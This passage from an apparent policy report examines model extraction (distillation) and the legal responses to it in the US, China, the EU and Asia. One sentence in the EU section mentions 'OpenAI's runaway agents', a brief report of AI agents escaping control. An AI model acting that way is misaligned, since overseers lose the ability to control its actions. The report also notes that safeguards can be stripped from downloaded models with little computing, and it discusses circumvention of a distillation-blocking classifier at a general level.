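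A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

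The government kept some control after the legal order ended. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to extend Mythos to foreign partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on doing so. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not provide that access.

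### Whether Commerce had the power

Mayer Brown doubts that existing law supports the order. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and cannot have been written with AI services in mind. The law also defines technology by its use in developing, producing or operating another item, and Lutnick named no such item in his letter.

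Treating access as an export also contradicts the three advisory opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks that power now. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

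The military intelligence regulation is a stronger basis because the models' hacking capabilities make the risk plausible. But it covers particular countries, and Commerce applied it to a student in Norway as well as an officer in Beijing.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not require one. His answer describes the bureau's practice with such letters but leaves open whether Commerce can use one to skip the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

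The courts may not resolve these questions soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but once Commerce had withdrawn it, a judge had little left to block. A broader licensing system could also face a free speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. When American officials license speech, courts generally expect prompt decisions and quick access to a judge, but Lutnick's first letter set no deadline for either.

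The November chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is easier to defend legally because it licenses hardware. When a model runs on a server in California, only questions and answers cross the border, so there is no comparable item to license. If a cloud company runs the model in Dublin, however, someone has to send the weights there. BIS could introduce a new control on those weights and make customer checks a condition of the licence. Developers could avoid it by serving foreign customers from the United States, but responses would be slower and they would have trouble with customers who must keep their data in Europe.

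### What a licence would do to a copier

Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, so a licence requirement would exclude few honest customers, but it would give the restriction more legal force. A reseller who never agreed to Anthropic's terms might still break US law by passing on access, and prosecutors could charge him if he came within their reach. A rule for all American developers would also bind those that now check their customers least, so copiers could not simply turn to them instead. The June order named only one company, so it did not bind other developers.

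Those who copy models mostly hide who they are, which makes a licence rule based on nationality easier to evade. A reseller who can pay an American to pass an identity check can get around the rule the same way, at a higher price per account. Stored conversations are a larger gap. If the rule only controls giving foreigners access to the model, it does not cover a laboratory in Beijing that buys an American customer's old logs. Most of the answers in those logs would not be controlled technology either.

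The Fable case shows how much a copier could collect in a short time. Fable was open to the public for about three days before the shutdown and for another fifteen between its return and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July. At the rate of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 640,000 exchanges a day, a copier would have collected 1.9 million exchanges in the first three days and 11.5 million over all eighteen. Whether or not Moonshot did anything like this, a licence imposed after launch leaves a copier with whatever it has already gathered, so a government that wanted to prevent extraction would have to restrict access from the first day.

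A licence designed to stop copying would also have to restrict many more models. Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. The incremental-risk test is whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. The capability test is only whether the model has a sensitive ability, which nearly every leading model does. Anthropic's defence of Fable relied on the first test. Neither test fits extraction well, because copiers also want skills that nobody considers dangerous, such as solving maths problems or repairing ordinary software. The licence would therefore have to cover any American model that is ahead of Chinese ones in almost any field.

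Most of the people excluded by a complete ban on foreigners would be innocent. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February. If 100 million of Fable's users live outside the United States, which is only a guess, the ban would shut out over 4,000 of them for each of those accounts.

### Four ways to license access

| Design | Who abroad could use the model | A copier's likely response | Main cost to allies |
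|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket licence | Only holders of individual licences | Open accounts in Americans' names | Nearly everyone loses access at once |
| Tiers of countries | Anyone in a trusted country, others by licence | Buy through a reseller in a trusted country | Falls on countries outside the top tier |
| Approved customers | Named organisations | Recruit or hack someone inside one | Small firms and researchers may never get on the list |
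| Delayed release abroad | Everyone, some months late | Use American accounts during the delay | Defenders get new tools later than attackers with false accounts |

A blanket licence requirement is unworkable for a mass-market product. The US Bureau of Industry and Security handled roughly 40,000 licence applications a year in the early 2020s. If a model had 100 million foreign users and one in a thousand applied, the bureau would receive 100,000 applications for that model alone.

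The 2025 control on weights was part of a tiered system meant to give low-risk countries and vetted companies easier access. Tiers suit weights because only a few companies transfer them and each transfer is deliberate. They suit everyday use of models less well, because the developer would have to establish where each customer is and who owns it, and a Chinese laboratory could still buy access from a reseller in whichever trusted country checks its companies least.

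A list of approved customers gives the best protection against extraction. An owner with 100 known customers can watch each one closely and notice if any sends requests on the scale of a copying campaign. Such a list is practical for a specialised tool such as Mythos but would destroy the market for a general one such as Fable. It also makes access a diplomatic favour. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. G7 governments have since discussed a shared scheme for trusted partners.

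Delaying release abroad is the least disruptive design, and it could work if the delay is long compared with the time before a model is replaced. Suppose a copier needs four months to train a copy on a model's answers, and the owner releases a better model every six months. Without a delay, the copy appears two months before the owner's next model. With a three-month delay, it appears one month after that model and has to compete with a stronger product. But a copier with American accounts can start on the first day, so the delay protects only owners who screen their American users well. The GPT-5.6 release did not test this design because OpenAI also held the model back from most Americans.

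### The case for controls and the cost to allies

The main argument for licensing is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. Hoefer does not commit himself to either test, but he thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily, because a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. Attempting an attack already costs little. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British government estimate that a full AI attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. The June order also led Anthropic, within 18 days, to build a stronger safeguard and promise the government early access to its models, although officials might have obtained both without cutting off hospitals.

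Nolan quotes the member of parliament Al Carns as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The order was also hard to reconcile with its purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order barred nearly all of the institute's staff from the model because they were foreign. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the restrictions because defenders use such models too.

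The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States affected the industry's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born and conclude that the ban locked out most of their engineers. That conclusion overstates the ban's reach, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But a developer that must keep a quarter or a third of its researchers away from its newest model would still struggle to improve it or to repair the flaw that led to the ban.

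### Evidence on lost customers

Critics also argue that licensing drives customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once downloaded. If so, licensing could help the Chinese developers it is meant to hold back. A Deutsche Bank analyst warned in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that lasting restrictions would be bad for American technology companies, whose valuations depend on worldwide sales.

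Graylin and Rosenwasser offer the most evidence for this. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". They see all three as responses to American policy. The advertising may well have been a response, but large models take more than a day to train, so Z.AI must have been preparing its release long before Lutnick wrote his letter. The announcements also show only what sellers thought customers wanted, which is not evidence of how customers behaved.

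The paper's figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose there from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as low prices, because it began well over a year before the order. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing a line of code. A bank with a three-year contract for Claude would not appear in these figures. The paper's examples of national models built on Qwen, in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also predate the order, as they are from 2025.

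A better test would compare foreign and American customers of the same size before and after 12 June. If only the foreign ones moved to Chinese models, the order would be the likely cause. Anthropic and the cloud companies have the records to make this comparison but have not published one. Even if they did, 18 days might be too short to show much, because a customer who lost Fable could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. A cautious buyer might also keep a Chinese model installed as a spare, which would not reduce Anthropic's sales until the next interruption.

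## China's position and its own rules on models

The Chinese government has denied the American accusations, and in its statements of September and October 2026 it did not discuss when extraction would be wrong. Its own rules on models mostly control what chatbots tell the Chinese public and who abroad may own or install Chinese technology. These rules still affect extraction, because Chinese developers now have models that others might want to copy. Under separate laws, China can punish companies for carrying out American sanctions.

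### Denials and warnings

On 9 September, the day after the US agencies published their advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". She credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the reporter's questions.

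Defenders of the Chinese companies often argue that distillation is normal practice, and Musk's testimony about American developers supports them. Mao did not use this argument in her reported remarks. It fits awkwardly with a denial, because it excuses the alleged conduct, while the ministry calls the allegations unfounded.

DeepSeek had given a more specific answer a year earlier, when Nature published the company's paper on R1 in September 2025. It told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by those models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible, but it does not address the later accusations about Claude.

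Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The ban suggests that some employees had been using it, although Anthropic does not sell it to Chinese-owned companies. They may have used it only for everyday programming.

ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the United States had ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and had sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property. The engineer's case concerns an insider, not model extraction. China's commerce ministry objected to both measures on 21 October. It called the federal ban discriminatory, said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries they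 operate in, and promised "all necessary measures" in response, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In September, Martindale had reported that China warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

The objection to the federal ban is the weaker of the two, because China also restricts what its government buys. On 22 June its finance ministry barred official purchases of products made by 46 American companies, mainly defence firms, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control body.

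### Registration of public services

China regulates AI services when they reach the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. Hogue-Spears points out in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the measures do not cover research and internal tools. Baidu launched Ernie Bot 16 days after the measures took effect. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

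The measures do not ban foreign models outright. Article 20 lets the regulator have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, requires anyone who builds a public service on another company's model to use a registered one. A Shanghai firm would struggle to get approval for a public chatbot based on Claude, even if Anthropic agreed to sell to it. The registration rules therefore add to the demand that resellers meet.

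Article 7 of the measures, which is more directly relevant to extraction, requires developers to use training data and base models "from lawful sources" and to respect intellectual property. In principle, the regulator could refuse to register a model whose developer had obtained training data through thousands of false accounts. It would first have to decide that deceiving an American company, or breaking its terms, makes the source unlawful in China. The regulator does not appear to have taken a public position on this.

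### The export catalogue

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the government added algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave it a say in any sale. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

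A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would also need a licence. Those trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, could not leave the country.

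The computing test is the hardest to meet. By the six-operations rule of thumb, training DeepSeek's V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Size catches more models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 荣 puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion as well. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, meets only the ranking test. A developer knows its model's size before training begins, but its rank depends on what competitors release and on whose ranking officials use.

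Most of the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad would fall outside ordinary licensing. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

| What a developer does with a restricted model | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
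| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Outside the controls |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model. Baidu needs no licence to let a bank in São Paulo use it through Baidu's API, but would need one to put the model on the bank's own servers. Under China's existing rules on technology exports, Baidu would first apply for permission to negotiate, and officials would have 30 working days to decide. After signing the contract, Baidu would apply for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days.

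The draft therefore does little against extraction. A foreign laboratory could send ERNIE 5.0 ten million queries through its API and train on the answers without Baidu exporting any controlled technology. The main concern is companies and secrets leaving China, as with Manus, an AI start-up that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. China's state planner prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Since 16 October, anyone who transfers a listed AI technology abroad, licenses it for use there or lets it come under foreign control has had to register first, even if the deal had already begun.

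The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and would require licences for technology that helps find software flaws. These entries will be hard to apply to a general model, because the same capabilities let it write an attack or repair a program.

### The release of open weights abroad

In July the Chinese government seemed ready to go much further. Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

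The October draft was milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the exemption for online services would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight of sensitive transfers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) stresses that the controls would not cover models already released and that later open releases could get automatic licences.

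On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that the account also said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". Registration took the two companies six days at most, which suggests the requirement is light for now. But this evidence covers only two prominent companies in the first week, when the government had an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

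Even an automatic licence gives the ministry a record of who plans to publish what, and the ministry could later make the licence discretionary without building a new system. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, described how China might handle its first model with hacking skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos. Three of its writers put the chance of an ordinary release with little intervention at 20, 35 and 45 per cent. Two of them thought it more likely that ministries and trusted companies would get access first, and the third thought the two outcomes equally likely. One reason for caution is that the gains from publishing weights are spread widely, while a security service can easily picture the harm. However, Moonshot released Kimi K3 without visible obstruction.

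### Laws against carrying out foreign sanctions

China began building its defences against foreign sanctions in 2020, when the commerce ministry created an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones. In 2021 the ministry gave itself the power to forbid compliance with particular foreign measures. That year's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government freeze foreigners' property in China, refuse them visas and ban dealings with them. It also forbids anyone from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Two State Council decrees in April 2026 systematised these tools and expanded some, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

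Decree 835, of 13 April, deals with foreign rules that extend to China's affairs. The Ministry of Justice leads the decision on whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state and how much the measure harms China's interests or those of Chinese companies, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* notes that officials may also weigh "other factors", which gives them wide discretion.

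Once the ministry announces its finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help carry it out. Foreign companies and individuals who take part can be placed on a "malicious entity list". Chinese parties harmed by the measure can sue those who enforced it, with guidance and support from the authorities, according to China Services Info's *Regulations on unlawful foreign jurisdiction issued*. Mondaq's *China expands its playbook* warns that executives and compliance staff also face personal risk.

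Decree 834, issued six days earlier, concerns supply chains. Rules of 22 June under that decree let the commerce ministry investigate foreign companies that break off trade in a discriminatory way or against market principles. The ministry can respond by banning trade or investment. In 虎嗅网's *商务部发布产业链供应链安全调查办法 建立出口管制双向规制机制* (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood cite the disabling of office accounts as a real example of a disruption that could count as harm. This should worry cloud providers, because they usually respond to suspected extraction by closing accounts.

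China has used these powers readily in 2026. On 5 August it put seven American companies on its retaliation list under the 2021 law, after US restrictions on Chinese electronics and on imports linked to forced labour, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). Two weeks later the Ministry of Justice applied Decree 835 to the European Union. It found that the EU had used improper cross-border methods in a subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin. None of these actions concerned extraction, but the JD.com decision shows that a foreign authority's demand for evidence can trigger the decree. An American agency seeking a Chinese laboratory's training data might meet the same response.

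### A cloud company under both governments

Suppose an American cloud company rents computers in Singapore to a Beijing laboratory and also does business in Shanghai through a subsidiary. The US Treasury puts blocking sanctions on the laboratory for model extraction, so the company must freeze the laboratory's property and stop serving it. If China's Ministry of Justice declares the sanctions improper, the company breaks Chinese law by complying with them. The laboratory could then sue the company in Beijing for the cost of the interruption, and Chinese officials could act against the company's Shanghai business.

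The company could ask either government for relief. The Treasury can license a gradual withdrawal. The Chinese ministry can give companies case-by-case permission to comply with a banned foreign measure, but White & Case describes this exception as one for Chinese individuals and entities. It might therefore cover the Shanghai subsidiary but not the American parent, which has to carry out the freeze.

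The company might instead close the account for breach of contract, because the laboratory had used the service for unauthorised distillation. This defence is stronger if the company has its own records of the breach and acted before the sanctions. If it closed the account the morning after the Treasury's announcement, a Chinese court would probably doubt the explanation. European judges have faced a similar problem under the EU's law against complying with certain US sanctions. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary could end an Iranian bank's contracts without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggested it was obeying the sanctions, it would have to prove it was not.

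Most American companies would probably obey Washington, because losing access to dollars and facing prosecution at home would be worse than losing a Chinese subsidiary. A company with large sales in China has more reason to hesitate, and its competitors might profit from whichever choice it makes. The risk of retaliation also gives cloud companies a reason to oppose extraction sanctions before they take effect.

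### Extraction between two Chinese companies

No reported Chinese judgment appears to address one company extracting another's closed model through queries. The best-known dispute involved an open-weight model. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing similar statistical patterns in the two models' parameters. Huawei denied the allegation, and the dispute did not go to court. The Douyin case did reach judgment, but it concerned direct copying of a model.

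A Chinese court would probably start with older cases about data. In 2016 a Beijing court ruled for the social network Weibo against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken more user information through Weibo's API than their agreement allowed. In 2017 a Shanghai court ruled against Baidu for displaying so many of Dianping's restaurant reviews that users no longer needed to visit Dianping. The first case helps a model owner whose customer broke the API terms, and the second helps if the student model replaces the teacher in the market.

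Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou opens 500 accounts with Baidu under false names, trains on ERNIE 5.0's answers and sells a cheaper chatbot. Baidu could sue for breach of contract and under the unfair competition law's ban on obtaining data by fraud. The start-up would reply that Baidu did not hold the answers as data, since the model generated each one on request and Baidu sold it. Baidu could still rely on the law's general duty of good faith, which Chinese courts have often applied to new kinds of copying. It would have a fair chance because of the false names and the competing product. The claim would be much weaker if the start-up had used its real name and built something Baidu does not sell.

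Damages might not deter a copier. When a claimant cannot prove its loss or the defendant's profit, Chinese courts can generally award up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000. By comparison, 16 million short answers cost about $480,000 at a typical American list price. An order to stop offering the student model would matter more to the start-up than damages.

If Baidu won, Anthropic could cite the ruling, because China has promised in an international convention on industrial property to treat foreign companies equally under its unfair competition law. Anthropic would still have to show harm in a market it refuses to serve. The ruling would also make it harder for the Chinese government to treat complaints about extraction as an American invention.

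### Chinese developers' interest in protection

Developers that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does, gain little from rules against extraction, and such rules would hurt Chinese companies that still learn from better American models. But a copy at half the price directly threatens a company like Baidu that sells access to a closed model, even if that model ranks behind Claude.

More Chinese developers may soon be in that position. ChinaTalk observes that some have already started closing models to make money, and that Z.AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no complementary business, such as chips, that would profit from giving models away. They need income to pay for research and training. ChinaTalk believes the heads of these companies are sincerely committed to openness, so the shift may be slow or partial. For example, a company could publish an older model and keep its newest one closed.

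The July talks suggest that parts of the government already want stronger protection, though the reported proposal concerned leaks and theft of proprietary technology. Beijing could punish an engineer who takes model weights to a foreign competitor and still tolerate Chinese laboratories that query Claude through false accounts. It would face more pressure to change its position if American or European companies began extracting closed Chinese models on a large scale, but there is no good public evidence that they do.

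### Shared methods and conflicting orders

Chinese and American export rules are more alike than the two governments' statements suggest. China's draft uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Biden administration's control on model weights, which also exempted open-weight models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said China had drawn on international practice and was not targeting any country, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

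China also makes extraterritorial rules. In June 2026 it put 10 American and 20 Japanese organisations on an export control list. According to King & Wood's lawyers, the ban covers any third party who passes them Chinese goods with military uses. A trader in Dubai could break it without visiting China, much as they could break US law by supplying a company on the Entity List.

The US and Chinese governments differ most over online access. The US order of June 2026 treated a foreigner's use of Claude Fable 5 as an export, whereas China's draft expressly exempts such use of Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that both states have shown the legal power and political will to decide which other countries may use their systems. The evidence is much stronger for the United States, which has cut off foreign users, than for China, which discussed doing so and then drafted a narrower rule.

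American and Chinese rules clash when one government orders a company to cut off a customer and the other forbids it. The November chip rule could create this conflict for a data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese laboratories above the American threshold. If the data centre drops the laboratories to keep its supply of chips, and China's Ministry of Justice declares the rule improper, it could be sued in China for obeying the rule.

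## Rules in Europe, the rest of Asia and other countries that use imported models

Most countries have no company whose models others want to copy and no laboratory accused of copying. They encounter model extraction when a hospital or a ministry wants to use a cheap model whose maker may have trained it on Claude's answers. The EU comes closest to regulating extraction, because its AI Act requires developers to disclose which other models they used in training, but the act does not forbid training on another model's answers. Elsewhere, the relevant rules are mostly general ones about data, government purchasing and chips.

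### The EU's duties on developers

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The developer must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

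Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is between the two thresholds. Since DeepSeek publishes the weights, it is exempt from the first two duties but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

Extraction weakens the link between computing and ability on which these thresholds rest. The act counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little. Suppose a laboratory collects 400 billion tokens of answers from a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the answers represent

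2 × 200 billion × 400 billion = 1.6 × 10²³ operations

which is under 2 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. A student could therefore gain a good deal from a stronger teacher and stay in the lighter category. The Commission can still move a model into the stricter category because of its abilities, but it would first have to examine the model.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models, such as DeepSeek with the original V3 and R1, have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so it had to comply from the start.

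The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. In September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's runaway agents rather than copying, said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office has limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its model evaluation unit at 36 people. A recall could remove a model from European cloud services and app stores, but it would not reach downloaded copies.

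### What a training summary reveals

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. A developer that trained on data generated by another model, "in particular for model distillation", must name any general-purpose model it used that was on the market. Moonshot would have to name Claude if it had trained K3 on Claude's answers. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), lists reinforcement learning alongside distillation in this part of the form, so the duty may also cover a laboratory that used Claude only to grade its own model's attempts.

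A laboratory that extracted Claude's answers gives Anthropic evidence for a lawsuit if it names Claude as a source, but risks a fine if it doesn't. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could seriously threaten a start-up. Collecting the fine from a company with no property in Europe would be difficult, but the AI Office could restrict the model instead.

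The form leaves developers several ways to avoid naming the teacher model. The Spanish portal describes synthetic data as data created by or for the developer. A reseller's old logs contain answers that Claude wrote for other customers, so a laboratory that bought them might list them as a private third-party dataset, which it need only describe in general terms unless the dataset's existence is publicly known. If a laboratory distils an open-weight model that was itself trained on Claude's answers, it names only the open-weight model. Chatbot answers collected from public web pages count as scraped data, for which the developer lists the main websites.

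The Commission gives competition as one reason for asking about distillation, because the information may help companies understand how others have used their models. But it leaves other laws to determine whether a developer collected its data lawfully. A developer could meet the disclosure duty in full by reporting that it had trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms.

Early compliance with the duty to publish summaries of training content was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, though many leading developers had released updated models since the duty began. Nobody could yet fine developers, so the result is better evidence of how they treat an unenforced duty than of how they behave now.

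### Adapting a model in Europe

A student model that a laboratory trains from its own weights counts as a new model, and the laboratory has all the duties of a developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that instead downloads a finished model and adapts it normally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Its training summary then covers only the data it added and names the model it started from.

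This leaves room for extraction inside the EU. Suppose a company in Lyon downloads V3 and fine-tunes it on 400 billion tokens of Claude's answers. That takes about 9 × 10²² operations, or 3 per cent of the number used to train V3 originally, so the company does not have to publish a summary. Gomes similarly points out that someone can strip a model's safeguards with very little computing, far less than would make them responsible for the model.

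A foreign laboratory can also shift its duties to European businesses by clearly excluding the EU when it releases a model. A firm that then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe counts as the model's developer, so it would have to summarise training data it has never seen.

### Britain and five Asian countries

Britain mostly applies existing law to AI. In Getty Images v. Stability AI (2025), the High Court held that an image model's weights were not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it, because the weights do not store the pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. Under the court's reasoning, a British firm that imports a distilled model would face little risk of a copyright claim over the model file, even if copyright protected the answers of the teacher model.

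Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice but contains no penalties. The AI Safety Institute's security guide covers extraction but is not binding. The government has been more cautious about Chinese online services. In February 2025 it warned ministries about using DeepSeek because the company stores users' data in China.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and mainly covers transparency, safety and uses with a large effect on people's lives. The government addressed the origin of models more directly in a state-funded contest to build a national model. Also in January, the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the contest, partly because it had reused a trained component of Alibaba's Qwen. A rule against reusing weights can prevent this kind of copying, but a team that trained its own weights on another model's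 answers could still pass.

Singapore's copyright law may help developers who copy AI models. Its 2021 act lets anyone with lawful access copy protected works for computational analysis, and contracts cannot remove that right. A developer there could argue that this overrides Anthropic's ban on training with Claude's answers, but only if those answers are copyright works. The argument would also fail for someone who got access by fraud. In 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three intermediaries in the chip trade with fraud, alleging that they deceived suppliers about where servers would end up. A similar charge could fit a reseller who lies to open accounts.

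Malaysia has acted on US blacklists. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), on 24 November 2026 the trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven firms that the US had just listed over suspected chip diversion. One was Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. These measures cover hardware, so they do not apply to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur who needs only a laptop and false accounts.

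India's government guidelines of November 2025 favour existing law over a new AI act. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers to protect users' data. At about the same time the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. Both decisions were about where data goes and did not depend on whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

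### Cheap models, American access and data-centre income

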